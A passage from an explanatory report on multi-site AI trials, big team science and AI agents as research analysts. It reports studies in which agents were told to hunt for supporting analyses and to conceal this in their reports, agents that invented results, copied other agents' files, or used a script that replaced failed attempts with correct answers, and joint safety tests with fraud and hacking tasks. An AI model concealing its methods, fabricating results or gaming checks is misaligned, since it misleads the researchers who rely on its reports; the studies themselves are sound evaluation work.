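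In the invented example above, ten sites would have agreed closely on a saving of 5%, and organizers could mistake that agreement for a successful replication. Sites that differ in how much people rely on AI would be more informative, because fewer people should refuse or withhold tasks at sites where AI is less common. If the measured uplift fell as refusals rose, the organizers would have reason to suspect selection, although the sites would also differ in other ways.

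### Control groups that use AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI may still use it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, in which the control group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees suggested supplying restricted laptops, blocking AI websites and keeping the two groups apart. Separation matters because people in the AI group can pass on what they learn, which gives the control group some of the benefit even if no one in it uses AI. The interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

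One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers compliance. It recommends that researchers track actual AI use with activity logs or screen recordings, and that their main analysis follow intention to treat, which means comparing people by the group they were assigned to, even if they didn't follow the assignment. A second analysis can estimate the effect on those who did.

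Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%. If 10% of the AI group ignores the tool, that group's success rate will be 58%. If 20% of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's rate will be 44%. Intention to treat then gives a difference of 14 percentage points. Dividing by the difference in actual use recovers the full effect:

$$\frac{0.58 - 0.44}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.20.$$

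This works only if the assignment affects success through AI use alone, and if the researchers know how many people used AI. If they miss all the secret use in the control group, they will divide by 0.90 and get less than 16 points. The first condition can also fail, because participants know which group they are in. Control participants may lose motivation, or try harder to prove they can do without AI. Researchers can still hide the group assignment from the people who grade the work.

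### AI use by online participants

Researchers who recruit online have little control over whether participants use AI. Earlier estimates of how often participants do so ranged from 0% to 35%, and relied on their own reports or on unreliable detection software. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured this more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and compared the times of their messages with those of 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026.

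Participants used ChatGPT to help with an answer in 1.00% of the submissions (interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable increase over the three years. Sixty-eight percent of the participants did this at least once, but the 5% who did it most often accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check.

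The 1% estimate could be too low, because three-quarters of these people also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week. An AI model classified the messages and agreed reasonably well with one researcher's coding of 100 submissions.

At this level, AI use should make little difference to most online experiments. One simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite found that AI help in 10% of submissions would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. An uplift trial is more vulnerable than a typical survey because AI is supposed to be useful for its tasks. The odds of AI use were also higher in longer and better-paid studies, and uplift trials tend to be both. The organizers of a multi-site trial should therefore measure AI use in their own control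 group instead of assuming 1%. If several sites recruit on Prolific, they should also compare participant IDs to keep the same few heavy users from taking part at every site.

### A stricter threshold and larger samples

The 33 guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents for the field and researchers have many choices they can exploit to get a significant result. The threshold can be looser for direct replications and very large preregistered samples. METR's first trial would not have met the 0.005 threshold. Its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which researchers following the guidelines would call suggestive evidence.

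Using a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 175 people per group at the 0.05 threshold and about 300 at 0.005, or 600 in a two-group trial. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. Few teams could recruit 600 people before the next model comes out, but eight sites might be able to if each recruited 75.

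The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has tested whether trials that follow them give more accurate results. Some of the guidelines could also conflict in practice. For example, blocking AI websites helps keep the control group from using AI, but it also makes the work less like an ordinary working day, and the guidelines warn against artificial settings too.

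### A procedure for a multi-site trial

Suppose eight sites want to know whether a coding agent helps professional programmers work faster. They could divide the protocol as follows.

| Part of the trial | Identical at every site | What each site logs |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Pinned model version, settings, interface and usage limits | All prompts and replies, with the version name and time |
| Participants | Entry requirements, pay, training and a test before randomization | Earlier AI use, test scores, and who declined and why |
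| Tasks | A shared set assigned by the organizers, with one deadline | Active time, idle time and unfinished work |
| Control group | A list of permitted tools, on laptops that block AI services | Attempts to reach AI services, and admissions during the amnesty |
| Assignment | A central system that balances the groups by AI experience at each site | The time of every assignment and session |
| Grading | One scoring guide, and graders who do not know the groups | Each grader's scores, including those for work graded twice |

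All the sites start on the same day and finish within three weeks. Each site runs people from both groups every day, so that news, holidays or a new model release affects both. Before random assignment, programmers say whether they would accept being in either group. Those who refuse to work without AI enter a separate comparison between the pinned model and an older one, and the organizers report how many refused.

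The preregistered plan also covers what happens if the tool changes. Ideally, the sites keep using the pinned version until the end, even if a better one comes out. If the model changes or disappears, they can follow the short-story team's rules, which are to stop assigning new people and start again with a replacement unless they have reached 80% of the planned sample. Anyone in the middle of a session finishes it and stays in the main analysis, because dropping only those who had AI would make the two groups less comparable. A second analysis excludes everyone in both groups who was working on the day of the change.

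If the sites have to start again, they all begin a second phase on the same date. This phase needs new participants, because the first ones have practiced the tasks, and a new control group, because the permitted tools and people's skills may also have changed. The organizers report the two phases separately and test the difference between them directly. If they discover a change only after the trial, they divide the data from both groups at the date of the change and report the result for each period and the overall average.

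The guidelines' template for the final claim includes the population, the AI, the comparison and the period. For this trial, the claim might read: "Among professional programmers at eight sites, assignment to this model version in March 2027 cut completion time by 12% (95% interval 4% to 19%), compared with doing the same tasks without generative AI. Claims about other tasks, programmers and model versions need further evidence."

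## Recruiting and coordinating the teams, and what it costs

An eight-site trial needs eight teams willing to run someone else's protocol, usually without extra pay. Psychologists have the most experience recruiting such teams, much of it through the Psychological Science Accelerator (PSA), a permanent network of laboratories that run studies together. The psychologist Christopher Chartier proposed the network in a 2017 blog post as a "CERN for Psychology", and more than 100 laboratories asked to join within a month. By 2022 it had 2,468 members in 73 countries, according to the Einstein Foundation (2022).

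A permanent network saves organizers from building a new team for every project. *The Psychological Science Accelerator* (Moshontz, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) explains that organizers often went back to the teams from their previous project, which shut out newcomers.

### Choosing a study and finding the teams

Researchers who want the PSA to run their study submit their hypotheses, materials and analysis plan, if possible with analysis code and simulated data. As Moshontz and colleagues describe the process, a committee first checks whether the network could carry out the study. Ten people then review the submission: six from PSA committees, two other experts from the network and two outsiders. Meanwhile, the director asks member laboratories whether they are willing to collect data, and the committee votes once it has both the reviews and the replies. Having so many reviewers makes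 sense because any mistake they miss will be repeated at every site.

After the vote, another committee chooses among the laboratories that volunteered, based on the sample size, equipment and mix of countries the study needs. Organizers outside the network can issue an open call for a single study. One such call, in the Psychological Science Accelerator's *2025-September* (2025) newsletter, offered co-authorship on a meditation study to teams that could get local ethics approval and recruit 40 to 60 people fluent in English.

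Laboratories that choose which studies to replicate may pick ones they expect to succeed or ones they expect to fail. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* therefore matched laboratories to studies by equipment and expertise, and drew at random when several studies fit. A laboratory could refuse only for practical reasons, though the organizers had to trust that the reasons were genuine. A call for teams to join an AI study should also ask which models each team can use and whether anyone on the team works for an AI developer.

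Baumgartner, Alessandroni and colleagues (2023), in *How to build up big team science*, recommend that everyone sign a short agreement before work begins, covering who does what, who qualifies as an author, and how the group will make decisions. In their experience, almost all successful projects have a core group of two to five people who commit a lot of time.

### Ethics approval, translation and training

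Studies with human participants usually need approval from an ethics board at each site. Baumgartner and colleagues report that some boards answer within days while others take many months, and that some charge more than $1,000. Some institutions have no ethics board. *The Advantage of Big Team Science* (Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) advises appointing one person to coordinate the applications, share templates and collect letters from institutions that do not require a review.

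The order of the work matters because an ethics board can demand changes to a question that has already been translated. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that organizers draft the design and ask every site about local restrictions before they settle the protocol, translate it and apply for approval. In an uplift trial, the restrictions could affect the main data, such as screen recordings and chat logs. European privacy law may prevent a site from uploading video of participants, and people may type personal details into a chatbot. Organizers should find out early whether these data can leave each country.

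In PSA studies, one translator puts the materials into the local language, another translates them back into the original, and the team resolves any differences. Teams also rehearse the procedure before collecting data. When useful, they film a session with mock participants so a committee can spot departures from the protocol.

Even careful teams submit data in inconsistent formats. ManyBabies, a network that studies infants, received 69 datasets for its first project. Its template specified that looking times be entered in seconds, but many laboratories entered milliseconds. Checking the files by hand took so long that ManyBabies built a tool for laboratories to test their files before uploading them. In an AI study, such a tool could also reject any record without an exact model name and time.

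### Authorship and disputes over the text

Most volunteers work in return for authorship. Publishing under a group name, as the Open Science Collaboration did, saves the organizers from compiling a long list. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that many researchers, particularly in regions underrepresented in science, get no credit from employers or funders unless their own names appear. Many projects now list everyone by name. Some journals limit authorship to people who helped with the writing, so the organizers should choose a journal before they promise anyone authorship.

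Contributors can also receive credit late. The preprint server PsyArXiv does not let authors update the contributor list of a Registered Report until the full manuscript is complete, according to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *2026-July* (2026) newsletter. A young researcher who collected data years earlier may therefore have nothing to show an employer. The PSA has introduced a form for documenting contributions in the meantime.

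Hundreds of people cannot usefully edit one document at once. In one PSA project, the lead team asked more than 450 collaborators to send comments through a survey form that separated serious objections from small corrections. Collaborators who still disagree can accept the decision of a neutral arbiter or publish a dissent. The Many Smiles Collaboration, which tested whether facial expressions affect emotions, offered space for minority opinions in its supplementary material. No major dissent remained, and the organizers had the impression that the offer had calmed many arguments. The same offer could help when a developer's staff and its critics work together on a study.

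Teams can also get similar results but disagree about whether a reproduction succeeded. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes REPROLANG, a 2020 project in which several teams tried to reproduce published results in language technology. Four teams worked on the same paper and found similarly large deviations from the original results, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. A preregistered threshold for success would have prevented this disagreement.

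### Where projects stall

Vaidis and colleagues asked 32 experienced managers of large projects to rate how often 75 possible problems occur and how much harm they do, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The most common rating was 4 on both scales for funding, collaborators' availability, missed deadlines and keeping track of changes. Ethics approval was rated almost as badly. The managers thought lead teams abandoned their projects less often, but gave this problem the highest rating for harm. It may happen more often than they think, because the survey mostly reached people who had finished their projects.

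The Psychological Science Accelerator's (PSA's) study of stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group, shows how long a project can take. It was under way by January 2021, and in October 2022 the PSA was crowdfunding to finish it. According to the PSA newsletter *2026-April* (2026), the team planned to send co-authors the final draft by 10 April, but the draft was still unfinished as of the *2026-May* (2026) issue, more than five years after the project began. In May, the team studying gender and leadership was also still waiting for reviews of a results paper submitted by early January. Organizers who plan only for data collection will therefore underestimate how long they need their team.

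Money is a constant problem for the Psychological Science Accelerator (PSA). Forscher and IJzerman (2021), in *How should we fund the PSA?*, calculated that the network had applied for about $12.9 million in grants and received $163,252, or 1.3%. One rejected application for €10 million accounts for most of the gap. Funders usually pay for projects with a fixed end, but a network needs permanent staff. *The financial cost of the PSA’s vision* (2020), published by the network, counted 115 roles to fill and assumed five hours a week for each, or 29,900 hours a year in total. That is the work of about 19 full-time employees at 1,600 hours each, and volunteers were doing most of it.

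The network later won a much larger grant from the John Templeton Foundation. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA John Templeton Foundation Grant Info Sheet* gives the amount as $977,068 over three years, from July 2022 to June 2025. The grant was meant to fund three full-time staff and four studies, with $160,000 set aside for data collection. The network planned to launch the last two studies in 2023. The newsletter *2026-August* (Eftekhari, 2026) still listed three Templeton-funded studies among ten projects, and it advertised four vacancies in the PSA's leadership. The network is still growing, however. Eftekhari (2026) reported in *2026-January* that its latest call for proposals produced four new projects.

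Forscher, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits, Barriers, and Risks of Big-Team Science*, argue that many of psychology's problems come from investing too little in the typical study, and that pooling resources can correct this. They say large teams are hard to sustain because universities and funders still assume that science is done by senior researchers and their trainees. They also warn that unaccountable leaders could take over a large organization, that it could become too conservative, and that its mistakes would be large. Large mistakes are a particular risk in studies of AI, where one faulty script can affect every team's results within hours.

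### ReproHum and repeated human evaluations

The closest precedent for many-team research on AI with human participants is ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. In these evaluations, people rate or rank a system's output. Two 2023 papers by Anya Belz and colleagues, cited in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), describe a reproducibility crisis in this kind of research. One lists unresponsive authors and flawed experiments among the obstacles to repeating earlier work.

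In *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), Loakman and Lin repeated part of a study of systems that explain why a claim is true or false. For each of 40 claims, people ranked three explanations, one written by a human and two by models, by how well they covered the important points. The rankings differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same conclusions.

In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum team repeated an evaluation of software that finds missing or added words in translations. The original covered German and Chinese, but the team could find skilled annotators only for German. The team confirmed the main claims but found some discrepancies, even though it used the same data, interface and guidelines.

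In both cases, the new team changed the annotators and narrowed the study. Two successes are weak evidence of how often human evaluations replicate in general. If each laboratory repeats a different evaluation once, the project resembles the Open Science Collaboration's more than a many-labs study, and there is no way to tell whether a result differs because the original study was weak or because the group of annotators was unusual.

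### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tested models together in three exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, as a proof of concept on one model. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

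The third exercise was the largest, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The network released its results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The exercise was meant more to find problems in the methods for testing AI agents than to rank the models (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

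In one part, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others could lead the agent to leak private information. Institutes with fluent speakers translated the tasks and judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Two other models judged the answers, and their verdicts differed from the human judges' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language.

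Coordination problems affected these results. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed for it, so the tool failed. Some annotators chose "pass" or "fail" for unclear cases, while others marked them as impossible to judge. Because each institute annotated its own languages, a difference between two languages could partly be a difference between two groups of annotators. Having some people annotate answers in both languages would help separate these effects. The agents also attempted each task only once per language.

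The other part tested cybersecurity skills. The British, Australian and European teams ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They began with identical settings to check that their systems matched, then each varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Higher temperatures lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

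The shared materials contained errors too. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Problems with the testing environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, although a better agent might have worked around them. The report lists 70 contributors, yet its summary misidentifies which model did worse at higher temperatures, so even large teams need somebody to check the final text against the results.

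### A budget for 30 teams

The main costs of testing a model are access, API credits and the time needed to agree on code. Testing people also requires sites, ethics approval and payments to participants. The budgets below compare 30 teams with one well-funded team that collects a sample of the same size. All the quantities and prices are assumptions, including $40 for every hour of work, paid or unpaid.

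For the claim about a model, each of 30 teams writes its own prompts to test whether chatbots flatter writers. Each team asks three models to rate 40 stories in two conditions, ten times each, for 2,400 replies per team and 72,000 overall. At one cent per reply, the credits cost $720. Each team works 30 hours, including ten on agreements, training and comments on the paper. A single team writing 30 sets of prompts would not need those ten hours for each set.

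For the claim about people, 30 sites run an uplift trial with 40 participants each, for a total of 1,200. Each session takes 2.5 hours of staff time and costs $40 in participant pay. A site therefore spends 100 hours on sessions, plus 50 on ethics approval, training, data checks, agreements and comments. Translating the materials into ten languages takes 600 hours, and a coordinator works full time for 18 months. Ten sites each pay a $1,000 ethics fee, and AI access costs $5 for each of the 600 participants who get it. The single team works in one city and one language, pays one ethics fee, and spends 220 hours on its ethics application, training assistants and checking data.

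| | Model claim, 30 teams | Model claim, one team | Claim about people, 30 sites | Claim about people, one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, code, analysis and writing (hours) | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Central coordination (hours) | 300 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Work by the teams or assistants (hours) | 900 | 600 | 4,500 | 3,220 |
| Translation (hours) | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| **Total hours** | 1,600 | 1,000 | 8,500 | 4,220 |
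| Labor at $40 an hour | $64,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 | $168,800 |
| Credits, participants and fees | $720 | $720 | $61,000 | $52,000 |
| **Total cost** | $64,720 | $40,720 | $401,000 | $220,800 |
| Months from call to submitted paper | 6 | 3 | 18 | 10 |

For the model claim, using 30 teams costs $24,000 more, all of it for people's time. Credits become important when the model works as an agent. In the joint cybersecurity tests, ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 3 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that is about $3,000 for one model at one setting. If 30 teams each tested a different setting, credits could cost $90,000, more than the labor in the table.

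The trial with people costs $334 per participant with 30 sites, almost twice the $184 it costs with a single team. The organizers may not notice the difference, because the sites and translators usually work without pay from the project. Their 5,100 hours are worth $204,000, which leaves $197,000 for the organizers to raise, less than the single team needs. A funder could therefore think the many-site trial is cheaper, when other universities and the volunteers themselves are covering half the cost. The cash figure is realistic, since the Templeton grant came to about $244,000 per planned study.

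The 18-month schedule is optimistic, given the PSA's record. It includes three months to recruit teams, three for materials and translation, six for ethics approval, one for data collection, two for analysis and three for writing. The first 12 months pass before any participant arrives. If the ethics boards agree to approve a type of AI tool, the organizers can choose the exact model version shortly before the trial starts, though newer models may still come out before the paper is published.

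With 30 sites, one person at each could finish the data collection in three weeks, working about 33 hours a week. A single team would need more than 30 assistants to finish as quickly, and if it took longer, the model would be more likely to change during the trial.

The extra money spent on a many-site trial mainly provides information about differences between sites. In psychology, these have mattered less than differences between experimental designs. A cheaper approach is the one used in Huber and colleagues' study of competition, where many teams submitted designs and one group collected all the data. If each of 30 teams spent 20 hours on a design, their work would add $24,000 to the single team's budget, plus the cost of checking that the designs work. Having one group collect the data would avoid separate ethics applications and mismatched data files. Organizers would still need local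 sites to compare countries, or to run tasks that require more laboratory space than one institution has.

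## Using AI agents in place of human teams

Most of the money in these budgets pays for people's time, so organizers may want to replace some of the people with AI agents. When 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, they put in 27 person-years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave a similar task to 150 agents, which finished in about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

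But organizers recruit many teams for their independent judgment as well as their labor. A second team is useful because it may notice what the first one missed. Using 150 agents doesn't provide that benefit if they all miss the same thing.

### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran an automated many-analysts study. They gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, which removes some of the vagueness that Engzell criticized in the immigration project. The agent then decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. One dataset was the soccer records that Silberzahn's 29 teams had analyzed. Another came from METR's first trial with software developers and was used to test whether AI makes tasks take longer. The third was a long-running American election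 survey, used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

The agents ran on four models from 2025, two from the Claude family and two from the Qwen family. Bertran and colleagues also gave each agent one of five attitudes. Some agents received neutral instructions, some were told to doubt the hypothesis, and some were told to believe it. The other two groups were told to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of their two prompts added "Do not mention this anywhere in your report."

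This produced 4,946 analyses. An automated auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each one and checked for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 (67%). About a fifth of the analyses failed under each of the first three attitudes, while more than half failed under the two that called for a search.

The analyses that passed the audit still disagreed, and in the election data some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The results also depended heavily on the attitude the agents were told to take. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was higher among agents given the most extreme instruction than among the doubting agents, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the METR data. The audit reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

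Most of the shift came from telling agents to search, since doubting and believing agents differed only modestly. Mentioning a hunch to an AI assistant therefore probably does little harm, but repeatedly asking it for stronger evidence is p-hacking through the assistant. Readers may not be able to detect this from the final report, because 43% of the analyses under the most extreme instruction passed the audit.

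The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as a quarter of the analysts. Those analysts had the lowest failure rate, 18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst of the four, but a model may also be less likely to flag choices it would have made itself.

### Why a wide spread is not independence

With thousands of analyses that disagree, it is tempting to treat the agents as a large and varied panel of experts. Their spread does not justify this. Suppose that analyst *i* produces the estimate

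$$\text{estimate}_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the correct answer, $b$ is an error that all the analysts share, and $e_i$ is the analyst's own error. The spread between analysts depends only on $e_i$. Averaging many estimates cancels most of the individual errors and leaves $b$ untouched, so a group can be widely scattered around the wrong answer. Giving agents different attitudes or a higher temperature increases the scatter without reducing the shared error.

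The correlation $\rho$ between two analysts' errors determines how much a large group is worth. If all the analysts are equally accurate, *k* of them carry as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, 150 agents are worth about 3.3 independent analysts, and adding thousands more would not raise the figure above 3.34.

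Gao and Xiao had 150 agents, all running on Claude models, study ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a decline of 4.6%. But every agent estimated the change by fitting a trend line, and none used an approach based on relative changes, as 58% of the human teams had. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions may have favored a trend line. Even so, anyone who saw only the agents' results would not have known that most human experts used a different method.

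Much of the disagreement also depended on which model the agents used. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and all of the Claude Opus agents chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents using OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. An organizer can therefore change the spread of answers, and sometimes the typical answer, by changing the mix of models.

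After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that moved to the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, mostly through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they should mostly have moved in the same direction. Organizers who want separate judgments have to isolate the agents. In trial runs without isolation, some agents found and copied the others' files.

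### Scholars and models making the same predictions

Gao and Xiao compared their agents with a human study that used different data. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, gave the same questions to 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI models, each of which answered once.

Participants predicted which features distinguish academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from papers that do not. Li and colleagues used machine learning on tens of thousands of papers to find the strongest predictors among 13 features, such as a paper's field and the estimated share of women among its authors. Before seeing the results, each participant chose the five features and the three pairs of features they expected to matter most, and said whether each would make a paper more or less likely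 to discuss inequality. Predictions that matched the machine-learning result perfectly scored 1, and random guessing would score 0 on average.

| Prediction task | Average scholar | Average model | 73 scholars combined | 25 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
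| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender inequality, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did significantly better than the scholars on two tasks and not significantly differently on the other two. Combining the predictions helped the scholars more than it helped the models. On single features for racial inequality, the scholars' combined score was significantly higher than the models', although the average scholar did no better than the average model. The other differences between the combined scores could be due to chance.

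The scholars gained more because their predictions were more varied, by 86% on average. The scoring method makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. If *n* participants have an average score of $\bar a$, and *S* is the average similarity between two participants' predictions, the combined score is

$$A = \frac{\bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)S}}.$$

For single features and racial inequality, *S* was 0.489 among scholars and 0.757 among models. By this formula, an unlimited number of similar models would score 0.478, barely more than the 25 models did, whereas three typical scholars would score about 0.51.

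Variety is not enough if people know too little about the question. For pairs of features and racial inequality, even an unlimited number of similar scholars would reach 0.365, well below the models' 0.528. On the last task, neither group's guesses were useful, and combining them did not help.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models are alike because they learned from largely overlapping text, so each additional model adds little new information. The models' written explanations were also alike. An algorithm that groups similar texts put at least 92% of the models' explanations in a single cluster, but never more than 32% of the scholars'. People share mistakes too. Nearly everyone, human or AI, who chose the combination of a social science journal and female authors got its direction wrong.

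This is one study of one unusual topic, and the researchers had not preregistered their analyses of combined predictions. It also tested predictions, while most many-team studies need people to design experiments or analyze data. But it shows that a group of models can be less useful than its members' individual scores suggest.

### What a trial from 2024 says about current agents

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* tested whether teams led by ChatGPT could reproduce published results. Only 37% did, and they took about three hours on average, compared with less than an hour and a half for teams without AI.

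The teams also looked for errors in the published code. Those without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, those with ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74, and those led by ChatGPT found 0.23. The AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms, so their main weakness was overlooking real errors.

All the teams with AI used GPT-4 or GPT-4o through a chat window. People in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or the code. They passed files to ChatGPT and ran the code it wrote whenever it could not run it itself. Participants later described invented reasoning and long, frustrating rounds of debugging. Agents now open the files, run the code and correct their own errors.

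The 37% success rate is therefore weak evidence of what agents can do today. Gao and Xiao's newer system, which used 2026 models, reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers it was given. They had chosen papers whose files made reproduction possible, but the organizers of the 2024 trial had also checked beforehand that the selected results could be reproduced. The comparison is rough because the papers were different, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

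The finding about assistance may last longer, because it depends partly on how people behave. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. A new trial would be needed to show whether a better assistant would find those errors itself or lead people to check even less.

### 936 agents doing research together

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues on a much larger test, which ended in late 2026. In it, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Most of their experiments were on small open-weight language models, so their work resembles the research that many-team projects on model behavior would involve.

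Checking worked well when agents ran the code. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When some agents recomputed others' main findings from those files, every claim they tested held up. An agent acting as the journal's editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

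Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They caught the fault in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the weakness. Another editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost less than four cents each, but reviews that cheap are only suggestions of what to test.

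The agents were also poor at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries, and in one case they presented thousands of requests that a server had refused as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. An organizer who relied on such agents to write conclusions would need people to read every one.

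Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans, but the ratings came from two Gemini models, which compared 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. How the work was organized seems to have mattered more than whether agents did it.

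The agents produced few new ideas. The most popular topic was continual learning, or how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Only 20% of the agents' 125 main studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, measure or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, whose reviewers look for novelty, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. The agents' studies scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty than ordinary preprints on a ten-point scale. Still, a many-designs study depends on teams that think of different experiments, and agents look weakest at this.

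### Dividing the work between agents and people

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out social science studies. In one, agents handled everything from the research question to the manuscript. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of 100 studies without these controls and in 16 of 100 with them.

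Some of the improvement may have come from approvers withholding defective studies, not from anyone making the studies better. That would still be useful to an organizer. But 35% of the studies with the controls lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect, so three approvals do not ensure that a study is sound.

Together with the other results, this suggests the following division of labor for a many-team study.

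| Task | Who should do it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the claim and decide what would count as a fair test | People | Fix both before any agent sees results |
| Find gaps in a draft plan | Agents | People decide how to fill them |
| Invent different experiments or prompts | Mostly people | Agents add variations, and the organizers label them |
| List and run alternative analyses | Agents | People add options that the agents left out |
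| Check code and reported numbers | Agents that can run the code | Use a different model family from the one that wrote it |
| Interpret the results | People | Compare each conclusion with the size and uncertainty of the effect |

Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, which suggests that the description left few important decisions open. Organizers could look for gaps in a draft preregistration the same way, by giving it to agents along with simulated data. If the agents' answers vary widely, the organizers can see which decisions the plan still has to settle.

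Gao and Xiao's newer system uses AI agents to run alternative analyses. One agent lists the possible choices and another rejects the invalid ones before any results exist. A third writes the code and a fourth reviews it. The system ran 1,755 analyses for the ten papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of valid analyses that supported a published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. Before people had looked at the code, the reviewing agents also caught two faulty statistical tests that would have produced plausible numbers. People should still add to the list of choices, because the results leave out any analysis that the agents don't propose.

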